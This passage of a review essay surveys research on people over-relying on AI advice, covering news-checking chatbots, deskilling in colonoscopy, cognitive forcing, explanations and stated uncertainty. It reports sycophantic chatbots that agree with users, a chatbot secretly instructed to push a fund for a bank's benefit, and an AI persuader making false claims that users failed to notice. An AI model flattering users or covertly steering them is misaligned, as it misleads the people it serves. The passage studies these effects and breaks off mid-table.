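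Feedback doesn't explain every pattern over time. The model predicts that trust drops only when people discover mistakes, but people may also lose interest in advice. However, in an experiment on LLM advice by Colombatto and colleagues, advice-taking did not fall over 40 trials.

### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Forty trials can still be completed in one session, and de Jong says most research on AI-assisted decisions is done that way, but gives no count. The longer studies mentioned above mainly measure whether people trust or rely on the AI appropriately, and don't test whether people can still do the task without it.

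Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each one, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged four new items without help. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, could search the web and was instructed to persuade participants of the correct answer.

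Within each session, the chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it, by 22.4 percentage points in the first, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third, or about 21 on average. Accuracy with the chatbot did not rise over the month, because participants started the last session from a slightly lower level.

Two other comparisons show what happened to unaided skill:

- Before using the chatbot, participants were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so this may have been chance.
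- On new items immediately after using the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. This is very unlikely to have been chance.

Both scores behind the 15-point fall come from the end of a session, when participants had just used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports the fall as a decline from before the study started. The scores from the beginning of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. These scores show that a month of being talked through the right answers did not make people better at the task, but they don't clearly show that it made them worse.

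The sharper fall at the end of sessions suggests a more temporary effect. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependence on the chatbot and mental fatigue as possible causes. Fatigue could explain the fall only if it grew from one session to the next, which is plausible, since the last part of the later sessions had six items instead of four and participants may have been getting bored. The study had no control group doing the same task without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to boredom.

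Almost all of the decline was in recognising fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points from each session to the next. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants therefore seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least while tired or fresh from using the chatbot. If they had simply become more willing to believe everything, they should have got better at recognising the real items.

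Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged, so none of this was over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice. Participants who began with a wrong answer were right to change it, and they did so in 81% of conversations. The model predicts the steadiest rise in trust when an adviser is never wrong. The share of participants' messages containing phrases of agreement did rise, from about 21% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. But questioning phrases did not become rarer, going from 12.8% to 15.6% with a peak in between. The conversations therefore give only partial support to the idea that people became passive.

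Rani and colleagues also compared what each participant wrote about the experience in the first and last sessions, and sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Participants | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive learners | 18 (27%) | From scepticism to confidence in the AI |
| Persistent self-reliant learners | 15 (22%) | Relied on their own judgement throughout |
| Dependency developers | 14 (21%) | From active effort to passive acceptance |
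| Consistently collaborative learners | 12 (18%) | Positive about the AI throughout |
| Growing sceptics | 8 (12%) | From openness to criticism |

The finding that a fifth of participants drifted into passive acceptance depends on how two coders classified short written answers, and the line between groups is unclear. Participant 48 appears as an example of both a dependency developer and a growing sceptic, based on the same remark about having been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. The remark fits either group, because someone can notice that she has become passive and object to it. The classification also does not show that the 14 dependency developers lost more accuracy than other participants.

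### A year of self-rated dependence

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed people for longer but did not test their skills. Their 114 participants had taken part in a five-week experiment in summer 2024 and answered another survey in August 2025. Both times, they answered five questions about their dependence on AI, for a total score between 5 and 20, and rated their positive and negative attitudes to AI on scales from 1 to 5.

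| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Average dependence rose by 0.86 points over about 14 months. The increase is statistically clear but small, and the average remained near the bottom of the scale, where the lowest possible score is 5. Dependence rose for 41% of participants and stayed the same or fell for the rest.

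Self-rated dependence is also different from over-reliance. Suh and colleagues distinguish reliance from problematic use, which is about whether a person can control how much she uses the system. How often a person uses a chatbot doesn't determine whether she over-relies on it, since even someone who asks it about everything could check every answer.

The original experiment provides some evidence on whether using AI more leads to dependence. For five weeks, it asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Among those who answered the survey a year later, average dependence was 7.06 in the first group and 6.58 in the second. That difference could easily be chance, though a study this small could miss a modest lasting effect. People who use a chatbot for months because it helps them may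 also react differently from people asked to use one by researchers.

AI systems changed a great deal during the year, so Suh and colleagues can't tell whether dependence rose because of changes in the systems or in the people using them. If the systems had become more accurate, relying on them more would have been reasonable. The people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The survey may therefore understate how much dependence develops among people at greater risk.

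The change in attitudes is harder to interpret, because both positive and negative attitudes toward AI fell in the year after the experiment, the negative ones by more. If people had simply been won over, their positive attitudes would have risen. The pattern looks more like a loss of strong feeling in either direction, as people stopped finding AI remarkable. It also means that people can come to depend on AI more without becoming more enthusiastic about it. The scales measure general opinions of AI, so they don't show whether anyone had stopped minding a particular kind of output.

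### Deskilling

In the model above, people miss mistakes because they don't look for them. After relying on an AI for long enough, they might miss mistakes even when they look. A person who leaves a task to an AI gets less practice at it, and may become worse at recognising wrong answers as a result. She then notices fewer mistakes, trusts the AI more, and practises even less.

Her results needn't show any of this. Take the person in the first section's example, who was right 80% of the time, the same as the AI. Suppose that after a year she overrides only 2% of the AI's right answers instead of 10%, and 30% of its wrong ones instead of half, and succeeds in 60% of those corrections instead of 80%. Her accuracy is then

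0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82

She now follows 14 wrong answers in every 100 questions instead of 10, and she is worse at correcting the ones she notices. But her overall score has gone up by two points, because she interferes less when the AI is right. An employer who looked only at results would think she had improved. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which Ehsan and colleagues found something similar. Performance improved immediately, which hid a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement.

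Using AI doesn't always reduce practice. De Jong describes research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players who received feedback from an AI. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

#### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence of deskilling, a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that points out possible growths. They used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three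 months after.

The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% of 795 before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 afterwards (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Among the most serious findings, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after, though these numbers are too small to rule out a real difference.

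The main objection is that other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The extra work may have left doctors tired or in a hurry. The study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou notes that inspection time could have a significant effect on detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that comparing three months with the next three can't rule out seasonal variation.

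The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Zhou considers this a major concern, and notes that it is unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the later period were assigned to that group at random. However, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and men in the study were more likely to have a detected adenoma, so this change should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after the software arrived, though this adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

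Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they behaved differently when the AI was unavailable. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for an alert might scan the screen less actively when the software is off. They could correct that habit much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

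#### Later studies

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

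The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that neither group did significantly better or worse once the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore disappear once people stop using the software.

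But the Norwegian results have other possible explanations. The experienced doctors detected no more polyps with the software than without it, which suggests that they weren't relying on it much, so their own skills may have had little reason to decline. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first and last phases, and normal improvement over that time could have hidden some harm from the software. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

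A study by Okumura and colleagues makes it harder to attribute the conflicting results to whether doctors were still using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, reports that the researchers followed doctors for three years at a centre that, much like the Polish centres, used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. Across more than 4,700 matched cases, they found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start got better, even without the software, while the others neither improved nor declined. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the software. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out.

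A loss of unaided skill might seem acceptable if AI is always available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. That gain of 8 points is larger than the 6 points that the Polish doctors lost. However, Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that such trials overstate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become used to AI and done worse without it than they would have before it existed. Zhou thinks this is difficult to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before each trial.

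## What reduces over-reliance

Most remedies for over-reliance try to get people to check an AI's answer before accepting it. Checking takes effort, so a person who weighs it up will check only if

chance the answer is wrong × chance of catching the mistake × value of a right answer > effort of checking

The person in the earlier example thinks ChatGPT is right 95% of the time and expects to catch half of its mistakes. If a right answer is worth $1 to her, checking is worth 2.5 cents, and she will probably skip it if it takes more than a few seconds. Paying her for right answers makes checking worth more. Telling her when the AI is unsure can make her think it is more likely to be wrong, and putting evidence beside the answer makes checking easier. Some designs instead require her to think before she sees the advice.

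### Money and immediate feedback

In their third study, Shaw and Nave tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. They gave 450 people online the same kind of puzzles and assistant as before. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback.

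| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The bonus and feedback made people reject wrong advice more than twice as often. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so the bonus and feedback didn't just make them suspicious of the assistant. But when people asked for advice and it was wrong, they still followed it about 58% of the time.

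The last row of the table makes the result less impressive, because accuracy improved most, by 22 points, on the puzzle that people solved without the assistant. The bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles, so more of them had a right answer of their own to compare with the assistant's wrong one. Relative to how well each group did alone, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about the same amount, 28% without the bonus and feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and 29% with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). These are rough estimates, since each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant. They suggest that much of the improvement came from people thinking harder about the puzzles rather than being more critical of the AI.

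Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so they can't say which mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone. They also asked about film details, which people have to remember rather than work out, and this makes it easier to separate effort from reliance. In their Study 3, people without AI got 28% of the questions right without payment and 27% with it. Among people with AI, payment raised accuracy from about 11% to 16% and reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six.

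In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, and payment still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. Payment can therefore lead people to reject advice they have already seen. But the people who were paid still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Feedback is hard to provide outside an experiment because it requires knowing the right answer, and people seek advice when they don't know it. It is more practical in training, where a hospital could give doctors old cases with confirmed diagnoses and tell them each time they accepted a wrong recommendation. Neither set of experiments tested whether people stay careful once the payments and feedback stop.

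### Answering or waiting before seeing the advice

Shaw advises people who want to protect their skills to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). Researchers call designs "cognitive forcing" if they make people do this or otherwise interrupt them before they can accept the AI's advice.

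In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

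Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
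| AI's ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its advice immediately lowered accuracy by 41 points compared with having no AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

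Across all questions, however, forcing raised accuracy by only 1 point. The 19-point improvement on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised it by nearly 5. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. They would have done better by accepting every suggestion, since the AI chose the right ingredient 75% of the time.

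Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, those who enjoy effortful thinking. Their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people choosing the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half of participants and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The halves differed more on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on that task rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, though the latter increase could be chance.

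Most advice-taking experiments already make people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and this doesn't prevent over-reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, people gave up about 28% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles people give to LLMs, notes that some researchers have found forcing can make automation bias worse. In an earlier experiment, de Jong and colleagues found that people engaged with forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If that holds generally, forcing helps least when people feel unable to answer a question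 themselves, which is also when they most need advice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing functions on longer AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before commenting on the work, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. A second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

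Ghosh and colleagues say in their abstract that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered them missed the fewest errors and did significantly better than the group that considered changes to the plan. But it did not do significantly better than the group that did neither exercise, and that is the comparison that tests whether the questions help.

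In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate comments than the group with no exercise. This may reflect a mistake in coding the results, because the same analysis makes the tasks with errors look easier, although people did worse on them. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for forcing.

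Forcing also takes time. De Jong points out that employers often bring in AI to speed up work, and that a company whose product makes people stop and think may lose customers to a faster rival. An experienced professional who can already judge the advice may find the extra step tedious. Forcing may also become less effective as people learn to answer the same prompt without thinking, much as they click through security warnings. Researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions, which are too short to show whether this happens.

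### Explanations and evidence

An LLM can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, so its explanations may not help people judge whether an answer is right. People may also take the reasons it gives as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely on an LLM more, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

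Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. For example, a completed sudoku is much faster to check than to solve. But to check that a summary of a long contract has left nothing out, a person has to read the contract, even if the summary comes with an explanation.

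Warren and colleagues studied explanations and evidence together by asking 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents the system had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

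| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people accepted the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But 83% of participants without an explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with just over half of those with one. Some people apparently relied on the explanation instead of the evidence, though this didn't lead them to accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

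Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence helped people assess the AI critically. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show what difference the documents made because every group had them. Participants accepted wrong verdicts only 36% of the time, far less often than people followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. However, participants could choose to "do more research" without having to do any, and that option would be less attractive to someone with a deadline.

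The study does show that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Only three participants opened no documents. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, an LLM's answers came with links to outside sources. Participants clicked on any of the links only 22–28% of the time, but they still relied less on wrong answers when there were links. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' reputation may have mattered more than their content. If so, links to reputable sources could also make people trust an answer that the sources don't support.

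Evidence takes time to read. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge the claims themselves, with no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that participants would pay attention to the AI's output. Reading the original documents may be the surest way to avoid relying on a wrong summary, but it also removes much of the reason for having a summary.

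### Stated uncertainty

An AI can also show people when its answer is uncertain. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 62.6% of the system's verdicts when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was lower. *Is That Clear?* reports that wording uncertainty in the first person can have a similar effect, as when a chatbot begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but". But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one of the immediate-advice designs displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better with that design than with the one that never displayed it.

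Such statements are useful only if the AI tends to be unsure about the answers it gets wrong. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and marks 30 as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 30 can catch three quarters of the mistakes. If the AI marked 30 answers at random, she could catch only about six mistakes with the same amount of checking, and she might trust the remaining wrong answers more than if the AI had marked nothing.

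Warren and colleagues deliberately paired high and low certainty with both right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage couldn't help participants tell which verdicts were right. Their result shows that a low percentage makes people more cautious, but not that it makes them more accurate. For stated confidence to improve people's accuracy, developers would first have to make it match the chatbot's own accuracy. De Jong cites a review in which Steyvers and Peters write that LLMs tend not to express uncertainty, even though people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty when deciding what to believe.

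### Chatbots that agree with the user

The remedies so far try to change how people treat an answer, but a chatbot's behavior can also encourage over-reliance. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with an opinion they have just expressed. Shaw told Dolan that he and Nave believe sycophancy is one reason people slip into cognitive surrender without noticing. Their experiments didn't test this, because the assistant's answers to the puzzles didn't depend on what participants thought.

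Sycophancy would also weaken Shaw's advice to form an answer first. Suppose a user is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and consults an adviser who is right about 80% and judges independently. They will both be right 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and both wrong 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). When they agree, the user is therefore right in 48 of 56 cases, or 86%, and has good reason to feel more confident.

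If the chatbot always agrees with her, its agreement gives her no information, and she is still right only 60% of the time. If it adopts her answer on half of the questions where it would have disagreed, she is right 69% of the time. In either case, she may feel as reassured as she would by an independent opinion. She can protect herself by withholding her answer until she has seen the chatbot's, although the wording of a question often reveals the answer the person hopes for.

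A chatbot's manner can also influence people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched for information using chatbots that differed in warmth, and could check facts with other tools. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm, even though 87% of participants used at least one of the tools during the experiment. Participants who trusted the chatbot highly tended to ask it to verify its own answers and avoided outside sources. Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a warm chatbot can still tell users they are wrong, but a company might design for both because users find them pleasant.

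Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the immediate-advice designs an average of 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62. That gap could be due to chance, but among people with a high need for cognition it was larger (3.75 against 3.44) and statistically significant. A developer that used these ratings to choose between designs would pick the ones that led people to accept more wrong advice.

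However, users don't always prefer the least demanding design. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one alone, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce the number of errors they missed. Ratings seem to be a poor guide to over-reliance, whether users favor the easier design or the harder one. People usually give ratings before they know whether the advice was good, and a user who never discovers a mistake has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

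### Warnings and training

A much easier remedy is to tell people about automation bias and hope that they guard against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists possible measures of this kind, including helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance and countering mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. It also notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision.

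There is little evidence that awareness alone prevents over-reliance. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all trained in evaluating LLM output critically, but they still did much worse when the recommendations contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

A warning can also reduce over-reliance and make decisions worse. The person in the first section's example rejects 10% of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time. Suppose a warning makes her reject 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and she still finds the correct answer in 80% of the cases where she rejects a wrong one. Her accuracy is then

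0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.736

She follows eight wrong answers in every 100 questions instead of ten, but her accuracy has fallen by more than six percentage points because she now rejects so much good advice. She learns from a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, but not where to look for them. It would help her more to know that the AI is reliable on, say, grammar but often wrong about recent court rulings, because she could then focus her checking on the rulings.

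## How far LLM advice changes what people judge and do

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with a known answer, but people also ask LLMs what they ought to do. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts report that 31% of regular users in Britain use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems.

Advice can change what a user does without her over-relying on it. For example, someone who sees a doctor because a chatbot told her to has probably done the right thing. Nearly all the studies below measure influence, and only the investment experiment has a right answer to compare people's choices with.

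### Moral judgments

Advice most easily changes opinions that people can state without consequence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone stops it by pushing a stranger off a bridge to his death. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. ChatGPT had written all of the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then said that pushing the stranger was right.

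| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without argument | 78% | 19% |

Answers differed by 43 to 59 percentage points depending on whether the advice was for or against pushing. Neither the argument nor the supposed source made a significant difference. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment can't show how far each recommendation moved people. But most people who face this dilemma say that pushing is wrong, so most of the difference probably came from the advice to push.

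The effect may be smaller outside the experiment. Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which would have removed people who paid little attention to the advice. They also used ChatGPT answers from December 2022, and they note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

Krügel and colleagues think people follow the advice because moral dilemmas are distressing and any advice offers an easy way out. They also think people justify their choice afterwards. Among participants who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the text was the same. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority.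 But someone with a low opinion of chatbots may follow one only when its advice already seems plausible, which would also produce a gap among those who followed the advice. Among all participants who saw an argument, the gap was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

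In their first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o had written it, but half of the participants thought the author was Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference to their answers. Participants still rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and considered him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. A study of this size could miss a modest difference in persuasiveness, but Krügel and colleagues found no difference with over six times as many people.

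### Convinced by reasons or deferring to the source

Landes and colleagues wanted to know why people changed their answers. Suppose a friend tells a man not to buy an expensive mountain bike. If he drops the idea because she knows about bikes, he is deferring to her. But she might point out that he only rides to work on flat roads. If he sees that she is right, her reasons have convinced him, and he doesn't need to trust her. People are often partly deferring and partly convinced.

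The distinction between being convinced by reasons and deferring helps to settle whether someone has delegated a decision she should have made herself. A person convinced by reasons has still made up her own mind. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring on moral questions is worse than deferring on factual ones, because it limits people's moral growth and leaves them with beliefs they don't understand. They find it odd, for example, to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. They think deferring to an LLM is worse still, because an LLM produces likely text whether or not it is true.

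Some philosophers argue that if an artificial adviser judges moral questions more reliably than its users, they will act better by deferring to it. On this view, a selfish person who keeps a promise because a chatbot told him to has improved, since it matters mainly whether people do the right thing. So two people can accept the same experimental results and disagree about whether those results show over-reliance.

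The second study by Landes and colleagues tested whether an adviser's track record matters, as it should if people defer to sources they consider competent. After answering one of two dilemmas, 490 people tried a program called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For half, hidden instructions made its advice useless. This version told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version −33 on average and the useful version 38.

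Everyone then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma, apparently from the same program, and answered again. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the program had previously been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice had a smaller effect, perhaps because most people started near the altruistic end and had less room to move.

The program's record therefore seems not to have mattered. However, both groups received sensible final advice, and the average rating of the useless version rose to about 1 after people read that advice. Some participants may have decided that the program had improved, and others may have judged the advice on its merits.

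In the third study, 663 people used only the useful version of AdviceAI, and all received selfish advice. One group received good reasons for the advice, a second received only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and a third received absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference could easily be chance. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

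They conclude that people defer to advice one answer at a time, as long as it "seems good enough" and contains nothing obviously wrong. Similarly, people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles seldom checked an answer that raised no doubts. But the reason for selling the laptop online is easy to guess, and the recommendation given without reasons repeated both prices. Participants could have worked out the reason themselves and found it convincing. To rule this out, researchers would need a recommendation whose reasons people couldn't work out on their own.

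### Political opinions

Political opinions are also only statements, but people may hold them more firmly than views about a stranger's laptop. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with someone trying to persuade them. They did not know whether the persuader was an AI or a person. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

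AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics and could win large bonuses. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

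Participants were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Someone who changes their opinion on a policy because of a false statistic has accepted incorrect output, even though the opinion itself can't be marked right or wrong. The experiments don't show how many people did this.

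Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence on most people. Whether regular conversations would have a larger lasting effect is unknown.

### Choosing an investment

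Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice that affected their pay and had a right answer. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

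Someone who invests x units each period ends up with

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate as the index, so the market's performance doesn't affect which is better. With 50 units, A gives 43.68 multiplied by the growth factor and B gives 42.68 multiplied by it. With 100 units, the multipliers are 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B. Fund A is better up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67.

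Some participants chose a fund without advice, while others discussed the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. In one version, participants learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Others talked to human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the person they advised chose the fund they promoted.

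| Chose the better fund | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
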